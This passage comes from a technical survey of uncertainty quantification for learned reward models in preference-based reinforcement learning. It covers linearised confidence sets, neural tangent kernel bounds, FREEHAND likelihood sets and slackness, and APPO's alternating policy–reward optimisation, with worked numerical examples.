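The reward at $x=-1$ is $pq$, and its gradient with respect to $(p,q)$ is $(q,p)=(0.01,\,0.01)$. The corresponding block of $H$ is zero, so the ridge alone determines the variance, and the standard error is

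$$\sqrt{\frac{p^2+q^2}{\lambda}} = \sqrt{0.0002} \approx 0.014.$$

The linearised method thus assigns a standard error of 0.2 to a type of response that people compared 100 times, but only 0.014 to a type that nobody compared. If regularisation had taken $p$ and $q$ to zero, the second standard error would be exactly zero.

The ridge implies standard normal priors on $p$ and $q$, and both should keep them because the comparisons carry no information about either parameter. The reward at $x=-1$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$, fifty times the linearised figure. Changing $p$ or $q$ alone has almost no effect while the other is tiny, but changing both together can have a large effect, which the gradient does not include. Under the linearised penalty, a policy could therefore combine a well-tested merit with an untested casual tone at almost no extra penalty, even if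 people strongly disliked that tone.

A linear model does not have this problem. With a single weight on a fixed feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the ridge gives a standard error of 1 at $x=-1$. In the network, the gradient features depend on the weights, so they change during training, and here they shrink where the method relies on them.

The answer also depends on arbitrary details of training. The weights $(p,q)=(0.1,\,0.001)$ define the same reward function as $(0.01,\,0.01)$, yet their linearised standard error is seven times as large. If another random seed left the idle unit at $(1,1)$, the network would predict a reward of 1 at $x=-1$, with a standard error of 1.4. All three networks fit the comparisons equally well, so the seed and the regularisation determine which one becomes the maximum-likelihood estimate. The linearised set describes only the neighbourhood of that network.

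Freezing the features avoids these problems. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive large-sample confidence intervals for the rewards of language-model responses. They assume that the reward is linear in known features of fixed dimension and that the comparisons test every feature direction. Their model also multiplies the reward by an unknown measure of each annotator's rationality, which creates a product of two unknowns much like $ab$. They fix part of the rationality function in advance to tell the two apart.

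### Sets of rewards instead of sets of weights

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the reward function they define. It is therefore more natural to build the confidence set from the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, which doesn't require inverting a matrix. In the two-weight example, this set contains every reward $kx$ with $k$ between about 0.61 and 1.39. It includes the reward defined by the copy at $(4,\,0.25)$ and excludes the zero reward.

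The pessimistic objective uses a reward only through the relative value $V(\pi;r)$, which is an average of reward differences. Two networks that agree on those differences therefore give the same objective value, however much they differ elsewhere. For a given policy, it is enough to know which reward differences remain plausible on the responses that policy will produce. The relevant differences change with the policy.

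Moving to functions also corrects the false certainty about casual responses. Any values of $p$ and $q$ fit the comparisons equally well, so the set places no limit on the reward at $x=-1$, and its worst case is minus infinity. A practical method has to add a limit. If the developer allows weights of at most 3 in absolute value, the worst case at $x=-1$ is $-9$. The penalty for an untested response then comes entirely from the developer's limit.

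A confidence set can still exclude the true reward if the reward class is misspecified. Suppose the true reward equals $x$ up to $x=2$ and stays at 2 for anything more formal. On positive $x$, the one-unit network can represent only straight lines, so the set puts the reward of a very formal response at $x=10$ between 6.1 and 13.9. The true value is 2, and more comparisons between $x=1$ and $x=2$ would only narrow the interval around a reward of 10. Adding a unit that switches on at $x=2$ would let the line bend there and make the interval suitably wide. A richer class reduces this risk, but the worst case is then taken over more reward functions.

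Switching to a simpler class with unique parameters has a drawback too. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that, under mild conditions, the best-fitting network always captures part of any relationship between inputs and outcomes. For smooth models with identifiable parameters, they construct data in which a relationship exists but the best fit is a constant. They prove these results for regression with unlimited data, and suggest that the lack of unique parameters is part of what makes networks flexible.

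It also remains to decide how much worse than the best fit a reward may be. The chi-square rule no longer applies, since, as *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008) explains, it requires a unique true parameter, and a single redundant hidden unit destroys that uniqueness. Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, works out what replaces it for least-squares regression. He considers the directions in which a function $f$ can depart from the best function $f_0$,

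$$d_f = \frac{f-f_0}{\|f-f_0\|},$$

and shows that the amount by which the fitted function beats $f_0$ on the data converges to

$$\sigma^2 \sup_{d\in\mathcal D} W(d)^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\mathcal D$ is the set of limiting directions and $W$ is a Gaussian process, which assigns a normally distributed number to each direction. In a linear model with $k$ parameters, the directions form a sphere in $k$-dimensional space and the supremum has a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Redundant units add a curved family of directions, so the supremum has a different distribution. The result holds even though the weights are not unique, provided the best function is unique and the set of directions is not too rich.

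Fukumizu (2003) proves in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks* that with at least two redundant hidden units, the likelihood ratio can grow at least as fast as $\log n$. A fixed threshold would then exclude the true function more and more often as data accumulate. However, *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) derives a limiting distribution when the weights are restricted to a suitable bounded set. These results assume that the network stays fixed while the data grow, whereas a modern reward model usually has far more weights than training comparisons.

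### Networks wide enough to be linear

Neural tangent kernel theory restores the ellipsoid by making the network extremely wide. When a layer has many units, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so the gradients are nearly the same at the end of training as at the start. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients. The inner products of those gradients define the neural tangent kernel.

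*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai et al., 2024) applies this theory to comparisons. The learner repeatedly chooses two options, observes which one a person prefers, and retrains a fully connected ReLU network of width $m$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on the weights' distance from their initial values $\theta_0$. The argument has four steps.

1. If the network is wide enough, some weights near $\theta_0$ make the linearised network equal to the true reward on all the inputs the learner will meet.
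2. Training moves the weights by at most $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$ after $t$ comparisons, because the initial loss is only $\log 2$ per comparison, divided by $m$.
3. Over so short a distance the gradients hardly change. Relative to their size, the bound on the change falls roughly as $m^{-1/6}$.
4. The logistic-regression argument for the linear case then applies to the initial gradients.

With $g_0$ for the gradient at $\theta_0$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every pair of available options,

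$$\big|[r^*(x)-r^*(x')]-[r_{\hat\theta}(x)-r_{\hat\theta}(x')]\big| \;\le\; \Big(\beta + B\sqrt{\lambda/\gamma}+1\Big)\left\|\frac{g_0(x)-g_0(x')}{\sqrt m}\right\|_{V^{-1}} + 2\varepsilon_m,$$

$$\beta = \frac1\gamma\sqrt{\tilde d + 2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

The matrix $V$ is the sum of outer products of the gradient differences in the data, divided by $m$, plus a ridge of $\lambda/\gamma$. As in the linear case, $\gamma$ is the smallest logistic weight. The number $B$ bounds the size of the true reward as measured by the kernel, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the linearisation error. An effective dimension $\tilde d$, the logarithm of a determinant built from the gradient differences, replaces the number of weights and can be much smaller than it.

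This interval concerns reward differences, as it should, and it avoids the false certainty about casual responses. An idle unit keeps its random initial weights, so its gradient at initialization has an ordinary size and the interval is wide where data are missing.

The proof requires an impractically large width $m$. For $T$ comparisons, one condition is that $m/(\log m)^3$ exceed a constant times $T^{14}$, multiplied by the 18th power of the depth and divided by $\lambda^8$. For a thousand comparisons, $T^{14}$ is $10^{42}$, while the hidden layers of large language models have thousands or tens of thousands of units. A larger $\lambda$ weakens this condition, but once $\lambda$ is comparable to $T$, the term containing $B$ keeps the interval from narrowing as data arrive. A separate condition, unaffected by $\lambda$, requires a width of order $T^4K^4$ for $K$ options per round, or about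 $10^{13}$ for a thousand comparisons between two options. Halving the linearisation error requires a network roughly 64 times as wide.

These are sufficient conditions, and a much narrower network may behave almost linearly in practice. But reward models depart from the theory in other ways. They start from pre-trained weights, while the theorem assumes a random initialisation that makes every initial reward zero. Developers often train the features along with the reward, but the theory rules out changes to the features. And $B$ depends on the true reward, so nobody can compute it from the data.

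Verma and colleagues use a different setup in their experiments. Their networks have two hidden layers of 50 units, and they replace the theoretical multiplier with a constant of 1.0. They also recompute the gradients at the current weights, and their penalty pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. Those last two changes restore the conditions under which the idle unit's uncertainty vanished. On synthetic quadratic and cosine rewards with five-dimensional inputs, the neural algorithms had lower regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best option) than linear ones. This is good evidence that a nonlinear model helps when the reward is nonlinear, but the experiments don't test whether the intervals contain the true differences as often as they should.

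### Error bounds for deep reward estimators

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, analyse how fast a deep reward estimate improves with data, without using linearisation. They bound the greedy policy's average loss relative to the best response. They split the error of the estimate into a part due to limited data, which grows with the size of the network, and a part due to the network's inability to represent the true reward, which shrinks with it. The bound therefore includes misspecification explicitly, and a suitable choice of depth and width balances the two parts.

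Their main addition is a margin condition, which limits how often the best response is only slightly better than a rival. For each rival, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with a probability of at most $1/2+t$ must not exceed $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=1/2$ that share is at most proportional to $t$, and a larger $\alpha$ means clearer preferences. Clear preferences help because a moderately wrong reward can still rank the best response first. If the reward has $d$ inputs and smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), the regret falls with the number of comparisons $N$ as

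$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, the formula implies the following.

| Margin | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha=0$) | −1/21 | about 2 million times |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | −1/14 | about 16,000 times |
| $\alpha$ close to 1 | −1/7 | 128 times |

The margin matters a great deal, but even the best of these rates is slow and worsens as $d$ grows. Real rewards may be easier to learn than the worst case. In simulations with ten inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that regret fell and then rose as networks grew, and that a broad range of sizes performed close to the best. Replacing some preferences with near coin-flips increased the regret, as the theory predicts.

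The rewards within such a theorem's proven distance of the estimate form a confidence set, but we can't compute that distance because it depends on constants the proof leaves unspecified and on the unknown smoothness of the true reward. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize earlier bounds for depending on the complexity of the reward class or on the unknown best parameters. Their own bound uses the learned weights instead of the true ones, but it still requires a positive smallest eigenvalue.

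Luo and colleagues also assume a finite list of responses, with enough comparisons to connect all of them. Their bound depends on this connectivity through one eigenvalue, which is zero if any response has no comparisons. Almost every possible response from a language model has no comparisons, so the bound is infinite.

Even if every constant were known, the set would have the wrong shape for pessimism. The theorem limits the total squared error over all responses, averaged over prompts, so the set is a ball with the same radius in every direction. Unlike the ellipsoid, it does not widen where comparisons are scarce. Taking the worst case over the ball would therefore penalise a response with ten comparisons only as much as one with a thousand.

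## A set of all rewards that fit the data well: FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues build their confidence set directly from the log-likelihood, so they need no measure of distance between weights. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, starts from a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate rewards, such as all the rewards a given network can represent. It finds the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat r$ and keeps every reward that explains the comparisons almost as well:

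$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D) = \big\{\, r\in\mathcal G : \ell_{\mathcal D}(r) \ge \ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r) - \zeta \,\big\}.$$

The number $\zeta$ is the slackness. FREEHAND then solves the max-min problem from the first section. Zhan's group recommend setting the reference to the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons.

Slackness is measured in nats, like the log-likelihood. A reward $z$ nats below the best one makes the observed choices $e^z$ times less probable. In the one-unit network with 100 comparisons, a slackness of 1.9 allows slopes from 0.61 to 1.39, and the zero reward lies about 11 nats below the best. For a linear reward, the log-likelihood near its peak falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)$, so an ellipsoid of radius $\rho$ is roughly a likelihood set with slackness $\rho^2/2$, which is 3 nats for two features.

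### How much slackness is enough

The set contains the true reward exactly when $\zeta$ is at least $\ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r)-\ell_{\mathcal D}(r^*)$, which measures how much better the best-fitting reward fits the data than the true one does. This difference is usually positive because the best-fitting reward also fits random variation in people's choices.

To bound it, take a single wrong reward, fixed before anyone collects the data. If people choose according to $r^*$, the expected ratio of the data's probability under the wrong reward to its probability under $r^*$ is 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this ratio exceeds $e^z$ is at most $e^{-z}$. With $M$ rewards in the class, the chance that any of them beats the true reward by more than $z$ nats is at most $Me^{-z}$. Setting this chance to $\delta$ gives a sufficient slackness of

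$$\zeta = \log(M/\delta).$$

For a thousand candidates and $\delta=0.05$, that is 9.9 nats, however many comparisons there are.

A neural network can represent infinitely many rewards, so Zhan and colleagues group them. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions, one below and one above, that encloses the choice probabilities of a whole group of rewards. For every pair of responses, the gaps between the two functions add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over the two possible choices. The bracketing number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of brackets that covers the class. With $n$ comparisons and $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the same argument works for brackets instead of single rewards, and the prescribed slackness is

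$$\zeta = c_{\mathrm{MLE}}\,\log\frac{\mathcal N(1/n)}{\delta}.$$

The theorem doesn't specify the constant $c_{\mathrm{MLE}}$, but the steps of the proof show that a threshold of $\log\mathcal N(1/n)+\log(2e/\delta)$ is enough. For $\delta=0.05$, this exceeds the logarithm of the bracketing number by less than 5 nats. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a threshold of the same form.

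Ben Yahmed gives a threshold with explicit constants, for a learner that chooses its own pairs. If rewards lie between $-S$ and $S$, the slackness at round $t$ is

$$\frac52 + 60(2S+1)\log\frac{\mathcal N\,\big(e+\log(1+t)\big)}{\delta},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is a covering number, a close relative of the bracketing number. For a thousand candidates, a reward range of 5 and 100,000 comparisons, this comes to about 4,500 nats, compared with 9.9 above. Ben Yahmed's sets must remain valid at every round, but for a finite class that requirement costs nothing, because Ville's inequality extends Markov's to all rounds at once. Most of the difference therefore comes from the method of proof.

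### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues rests on three assumptions. People's choices follow a known link function, such as the sigmoid of the Bradley-Terry model. Every reward in the class lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. And the class contains the true reward, an assumption called realisability. With the slackness above, the policy $\hat\pi$ that FREEHAND returns then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

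$$J(\pi;r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*) \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log\big(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

for a competitor $\pi$, where $c$ is another unspecified constant.

- $C(\pi)$ is the data-coverage coefficient from the first section. It is zero for the reference policy.
- $\kappa$ is the $1/\gamma$ of the linear case, the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope. For the sigmoid it is about 5 for a reward range of 1, about 150 for a range of 5 and about 22,000 for a range of 10.
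- $\log\mathcal N(1/n)$ measures the size of the reward class. For a linear reward it is at most of order $d\log n$, and the theorem then recovers the linear result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.
- $n$ is the number of comparisons.

The proof first uses the slackness to show that the set contains $r^*$. It then shows that, for every reward in the set, the mean squared error in the predicted choice probabilities is at most of order $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n$ on pairs like those in the data. Zhan's group take this step from earlier papers. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), which follows their treatment of the maximum-likelihood estimate, reports that no proof of the exact statement it needed could be found, and gives one.

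The next step converts errors in probability into errors in reward. Raising the reward gap from 4 to 5 moves the choice probability only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, so a reward can be off by a whole unit in this range and still predict choices well. The factor $\kappa$ allows for the worst such case. Finally, $C(\pi)$ converts the average error on the data into an error for the competitor. As in the linear case, the data need not cover the policies that the algorithm rejects. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents this as a general lesson about optimising lower confidence bounds, where the guarantee depends only on how much the bound underestimates the best policy's value.

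Even small classes need a lot of data under this bound. With a thousand candidate rewards, a coverage coefficient of 1 and, for illustration, $c=1$, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.5 takes about 900,000 comparisons if rewards range from 0 to 5. If they range from 0 to 1, guaranteeing the equivalent shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 26,000.

Nobody can check realisability directly, because the true reward is unknown. Suppose the class doesn't contain the true reward, but its closest member gets every reward gap right to within 0.1. That member can fit the data worse than the true reward by about 0.00125 nats per comparison, or 125 nats over 100,000 comparisons. Another reward in the class could then fit more than 10 nats better than the closest member while erring badly elsewhere, and a set with a slackness of 10 nats would exclude the closest member. To rule this out, the slackness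 would have to grow in proportion to the size of the dataset.

In robotics, the dynamics of the environment may also be unknown. FREEHAND then builds a second likelihood set for the dynamics and takes the worst case over both sets. The second set is unnecessary for a language model, because each new token simply extends the text.

### Coverage of whole trajectories

If the reference distribution is the one that produced the data, $C(\pi)$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$, where $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the largest ratio of any trajectory's probability under the competitor to its probability in the data. $C(\pi)$ can reach this bound when the reward class contains every possible function. Theory for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a reward is observed at every step, typically uses $C_{\mathrm{st}}$, the largest ratio for any single state and action.

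The trajectory ratio can be much larger than the per-step ratio. Suppose the competitor always takes action $a$, while the data contain $a$ at each step independently with probability $1/C$. The per-step ratio is then $C$, but the trajectory ratio over $H$ steps is $C^H$. With $C=1.1$ and $H=100$, $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is about 14,000. Zhan and colleagues state this gap as a proposition, although the example in their proof makes the trajectory ratio infinite.

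They also prove that per-step coverage is not enough. Their example has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and only the last two steps affect the reward. Either $a$ earns 1 at each of those steps and $b$ earns 0, or the reverse.

| Last two actions | In the data? | Total reward if $a$ is good | Total reward if $b$ is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, a$ | no | 2 | 0 |
| $a, b$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $b, a$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
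| $b, b$ | no | 0 | 2 |

If the two trajectories in the data are equally common, each action appears half the time at each of these steps, so the per-step ratio for the best policy is only 2. But both trajectories in every comparison have total reward 1, so each is equally likely to be preferred, whichever action is good. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 in one of them, however many comparisons there are.

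Zhan's group prove that even when the best trajectory appears in the data, every algorithm loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{(C_{\mathrm{tr}}-1)/n}$ on the hardest problems for large $n$. FREEHAND's bound nearly matches this dependence on coverage and sample size. The lower bound doesn't contain the bracketing number, so it isn't evidence that a large class needs the prescribed slackness.

The example with two trajectories relies on an unusual dataset, in which the choice at one step determines the choice at the next. If a policy had picked each action independently with equal probability, an eighth of the comparisons would be between $a,a$ and $b,b$, which would reveal the better action. Ren and Xie (2026) show more generally, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, that per-step coverage suffices when the reward is a sum over steps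 and the data come from a policy whose choices depend only on the current state. Their pessimistic algorithm has an error of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{st}}/n}$ when each trajectory has a numerical score, and they extend the result to comparisons, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

This helps in robotics, where many trajectories pass through the same states. It helps much less with language models, where the state before the last token is the whole preceding text, so covering every state and action at that step means covering complete responses. The result also does not extend to every kind of trajectory reward. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, about a million for 20 steps.

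Labellers can also compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse the case where people judge an action by the total reward that would follow if all later actions were optimal. The constant $\kappa$ then depends on how much reward one action can lose relative to the best one, which can stay small in long tasks. They pick the action with the highest estimated advantage, without using a confidence set. The guarantee requires that there are few states where the best action is only slightly better than the others, and that the data cover all actions in the states the optimal policy visits.

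### The prescribed slackness for a large network

For a network with $p$ weights, the standard way to bound the bracketing number is to place a fine grid on every weight, which gives a bound on $\log\mathcal N$ of order $p$ times a logarithm. The bracketing number counts functions, so copies of a network that compute the same function don't add to it, but removing them lowers the bound only slightly. For a layer with 1,000 units, removing the copies made by reordering the units, of which there are up to $1{,}000!$, lowers the bound on $\log\mathcal N$ by about 5,900, while the connections between two such layers contain a million weights.

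We can compare these figures with the largest amounts by which a reward's log-likelihood can fall below that of the best fit. A reward that rates all responses equally gives each choice a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is $-\log 2\approx-0.693$ nats per comparison, or about $-69{,}300$ nats over 100,000 comparisons. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the worst possible reward favors the wrong response by 5 every time, and its log-likelihood is $-\log(1+e^5)\approx-5.007$ nats per comparison, or about $-501{,}000$ in total. No log-likelihood can exceed zero, so the first reward is at most about 69,300 nats below the best fit, and the second at most about 501,000.

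| Quantity, for 100,000 comparisons and a reward range of 5 | Nats |
|---|---|
| Slackness for 4,000 fixed features, from the chi-square rule | about 2,070 |
| Slackness for 4,000 fixed features, from bracketing (constants set to 1) | roughly 50,000 |
| Most that a constant reward can lose | about 69,300 |
| Most that any reward can lose | about 501,000 |
| Slackness for a network of 3 million parameters | 3 million or more |
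| Slackness for a network of a billion parameters | a billion or more |

With a billion parameters, the prescribed slackness is about 2,000 times the largest possible loss, so the set is the entire class. The set is the entire class even for the 3-million-parameter proxy, the smallest in the over-optimisation study by Gao and colleagues. The guarantee still holds, but the comparisons no longer influence the policy. A network can turn any reward $r$ into $5-r$ by reversing the signs in its last layer and adding a constant. For every reward under which a policy scores higher than the reference, the class therefore contains one under which it scores lower by the same amount, so the max-min solution is to keep the reference policy.

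Excluding the constant reward would take at least 1.4 billion comparisons for a network of this size, even if the best reward predicted every choice with certainty.

### How small a valid set could be

The prescription is sufficient but not necessary, because it covers every reward in the class at once, to a uniform precision over all pairs of responses, including pairs that never occur. The slackness needed for a particular dataset is only $\ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r)-\ell_{\mathcal D}(r^*)$. The true reward's expected loss is at most $\log 2$ per comparison, so for 100,000 comparisons, about 69,300 nats plus a small margin for chance is enough, whatever the size of the class.

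Such a set would be valid but of little use. A constant reward gives every policy a relative value of zero. Once it belongs to the set, no policy has a positive worst-case value, and the objective gives no reason to leave the reference policy. A useful slackness therefore has to satisfy

$$\ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r)-\ell_{\mathcal D}(r^*) \;\le\; \zeta \;<\; \ell_{\mathcal D}(\hat r)-\ell_{\mathcal D}(\text{constant}).$$

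Suppose the true reward gap is 1 in every pair, so that the better response wins 73 per cent of the time. Over 100,000 comparisons, the true reward's log loss is about 58,200 nats, which is 11,100 less than a constant reward's. With 4,000 fixed features, the best fit's loss is on average about 2,000 nats lower than the true reward's, so the useful range runs from about 2,000 to 13,100 nats.

If each response appears in only one comparison, a network flexible enough to memorise every label can give every winner a reward of 5 and every loser 0, with a total log loss of only about 670 nats. The useful range of slackness then runs from about 57,500 to 68,600, so a set with a slackness of 10 would exclude the true reward. Even at the lower end of the range, the set includes rewards that reverse the memorised preference by the full gap of 5 in 11,500 pairs, because each reversal adds only 5 nats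 to the loss.

Developers usually stop training well before a network memorises its labels. The trained reward then has a lower likelihood than the maximum over the class, and the true reward's likelihood may be only slightly lower than the trained reward's, or even higher. Early stopping therefore reduces the slackness needed to include the true reward. But the class still contains rewards that memorise the labels, and these have a higher likelihood than the trained one. A set defined by likelihood therefore includes them, along with many variants that reverse some of the preferences.

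Nobody knows where the useful range of slackness begins for a real reward model, because it depends on the likelihood of the true reward, which depends on how consistently people choose. If people almost always prefer the better response, the true reward fits the data nearly perfectly and a small slackness may be enough. But if their choices are noisy, a flexible network can fit the noise and reach a much higher likelihood than the true reward.

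### Choosing the slackness in practice

Zhan and colleagues report no experiments. For practical use, they suggest replacing the limit on the likelihood with a weighted penalty, so the developer chooses a multiplier instead of a slackness. A fixed multiplier can imply a different slackness for different policies.

Other work keeps the likelihood set in the theory but not in the implementation. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* restates FREEHAND's set and extends its guarantee in an informal theorem, but its experiments normalise and average the outputs of several reward models. *OPRIDE* defines a set by the squared differences between predicted reward gaps, with an unspecified constant in its radius. Its implementation instead trains several reward and value models and gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates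 disagree most. The researchers set the reduced weight and the share of the data it applies to by hand, trying weights from 0.5 to 0.95 and recommending 0.7 to 0.8.

A small slackness would be hard to enforce precisely. Over 100,000 comparisons, a slackness of 10 nats allows a difference of only 0.0001 in average training loss. If two training runs end with average losses of 0.500 and 0.501, their total losses differ by 100 nats, so a set with a slackness of 10 around the better run would exclude the other. A developer would have to test each candidate on the whole dataset, because a batch of 512 comparisons estimates the average loss with a standard error of about 0.02.

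A developer who tunes the slackness by hand loses the guarantee that the set contains the true reward with a stated probability, and therefore also the guarantee that the policy is no worse than the reference. Held-out comparisons from the same source can't restore these guarantees, because they rarely include the kinds of response that the new policy produces more often. To choose the slackness by how well the resulting policy performs, the developer needs new human judgements of that policy's outputs, or a trusted substitute.

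The slackness tuned on one dataset may also be wrong for a larger one. With fixed features and a realisable reward, the necessary slackness stays about the same as comparisons are added, but for a network that can memorise every label, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

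## Optimising the policy and the reward together: APPO

Even with a likelihood set of the right size, a developer must still find the policy whose relative value $V(\pi;r)$ is highest under the least favourable reward in the set. Without the formula of the linear case, this requires a search for the worst reward inside a search for the best policy. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) propose APPO, an algorithm that replaces the nested search with a game that alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward.

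### Why the joint search is hard

The relative value is linear in the response probabilities when the rewards are fixed, and linear in the rewards when the probabilities are fixed, so the problem would be easy if an algorithm could set each response's probability and reward directly. Language models have too many possible responses for this, so developers adjust the weights of two networks instead. Neither search is convex in the weights, so gradient descent may not find the least favourable reward, and gradient ascent may not find the best policy.

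An incomplete search for the worst reward makes a policy look safer than it is. Let $m(\pi)$ be the value that the search reports for policy $\pi$, and suppose it never exceeds the true minimum by more than $\varepsilon$. If the set contains the true reward and $\hat\pi$ has the highest reported value, then for every competitor $\pi$

$$V(\hat\pi;r^*) \;\ge\; m(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; m(\pi)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}V(\pi;r)-\varepsilon.$$

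The guarantee therefore weakens by only $\varepsilon$. Unfortunately, nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for a large network, because that would require knowing the true minimum.

Because the least favourable reward changes with the policy, a training run with 10,000 policy updates would need 10,000 searches over reward networks. In practice, developers would take a few gradient steps on the reward after each policy update, so the policy would always train against a slightly outdated reward.

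Even if both searches succeed, the chosen policy's overestimate is hard to control. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the policy and the error in $\hat r$ depending on the same comparisons. Suppose 1,000 responses have the same true reward, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.2. The expected error is zero if a policy picks a response without using the estimates, but if it picks the response with the highest estimate, that estimate exceeds the true reward by about 0.65 on average.

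FREEHAND handles this dependence with a guarantee that covers all policies at once, which requires more slackness for a larger reward class. Alternating updates add more dependence because each new reward depends on the current policy, which depends on all the earlier rewards.

### The order of the two choices

The order in which the algorithm chooses the policy and the reward also matters. In a simple example, there are two responses, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The only plausible rewards are $(1,0)$, which makes the first response better, and $(0,1)$, which makes the second better. The relative values are as follows.

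| Policy | Reward $(1,0)$ | Reward $(0,1)$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always the second response | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each response half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The max-min problem fixes the policy first, then evaluates it under the reward that is worst for it. The solution is the equal mixture, whose worst-case value is 0.

If the order is reversed, the algorithm first looks for the reward under which the best policy gains least. The two rewards tie, because the best policy gains 0.5 under either. Whichever one the algorithm picks, the best response to it puts all the probability on one answer. The objective is then 0.5, but the policy's worst-case gain is −0.5.

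Making the set convex doesn't fully solve this. Suppose we add every average of the two rewards, $(w,1-w)$ with $w$ between 0 and 1. The least favourable reward in the reversed problem is now $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and both orders give a value of 0, as von Neumann's minimax theorem requires. But every policy is optimal under this reward, including the one that always gives the first response, whose worst-case value is still −0.5. An algorithm that finds this reward and then trains a policy on it may return any of these policies. This matters for PET and RPO, two language-model methods that look for a pessimistic reward before choosing a policy.

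For neural networks, the two values may not even be equal. Representing the average of two networks generally takes a network twice as wide, so the rewards that a network of fixed size can represent don't form a convex set.

Alternating between optimising the policy and the reward creates a different problem, because the updates can cycle forever. If the policy always gives the first response, the worst reward is $(0,1)$. The best policy for that reward always gives the second response. The worst reward for this new policy is $(1,0)$, which makes the first response best again. Every policy in the cycle has a worst case of −0.5.

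Small gradient steps don't help in this example. Let $x$ be the probability of the first response minus 0.5, and let $y=2w-1$, so that the relative value is $xy$. Simultaneous steps of size $s$ change $x$ by $sy$ and $y$ by $-sx$. This multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+s^2$, so the pair spirals away from the solution at $(0,0)$. With steps of 0.1, its distance from the solution grows by 64 per cent over 100 steps, unless it reaches the limits on $x$ and $y$ first.

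However, averaging the policies in the cycle gives the equal mixture, which is the right answer. APPO's theory relies on this kind of averaging.

### A penalty in place of the set

In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues work out the weighted penalty that they suggest as a practical replacement for the likelihood set:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\ V(\pi;r)-\beta\,\ell_{\mathcal D}(r).$$

The multiplier $\beta$ sets how heavily a poor fit is penalised. Both networks are then trained by gradient steps. The policy update samples a trajectory from the policy and makes the actions in it more likely, in proportion to the trajectory's reward under the current reward network. The reward update samples one trajectory from the policy, another from the reference distribution and a comparison from the dataset. It lowers the reward of the policy's trajectory, raises the reward of the reference trajectory and makes the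 recorded choice more probable under the reward network.

The appendix contains no proof that these updates converge. The group expect the method to work because Rigter and colleagues had used a similar relaxation successfully in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The printed formula for the gradient from a single sampled comparison omits a factor of $n$, which is needed because $\ell_{\mathcal D}$ is a sum over $n$ comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, code that follows the formula as printed would apply only a hundred-thousandth of the intended penalty.

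Choosing $\beta$ is not much easier than choosing the slackness. With a linear reward, and approximating the log-likelihood by a quadratic near its peak, the multiplier that corresponds to an ellipsoid of radius $\rho$ is

$$\beta=\frac{\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}}{\rho}.$$

It depends on the policy. In the two-feature example, it is 0.08 for response A and 0.41 for response B. If a developer used 0.41 for both, the least favourable reward for A would be only 0.12 nats below the best fit, instead of 3. That reward would reduce A's estimated gain from 0.5 to about 0.40, whereas the ellipsoid reduces it to 0.01.

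The multiplier $\beta$ also has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because the length $\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}$ does. If $\beta$ were constant, the implied slackness would fall towards zero and the worst-case reward would approach the maximum-likelihood estimate faster than the estimation error shrinks. With $\beta=1/n$, the worst-case reward would stay a fixed distance from the estimate as $n$ grew.

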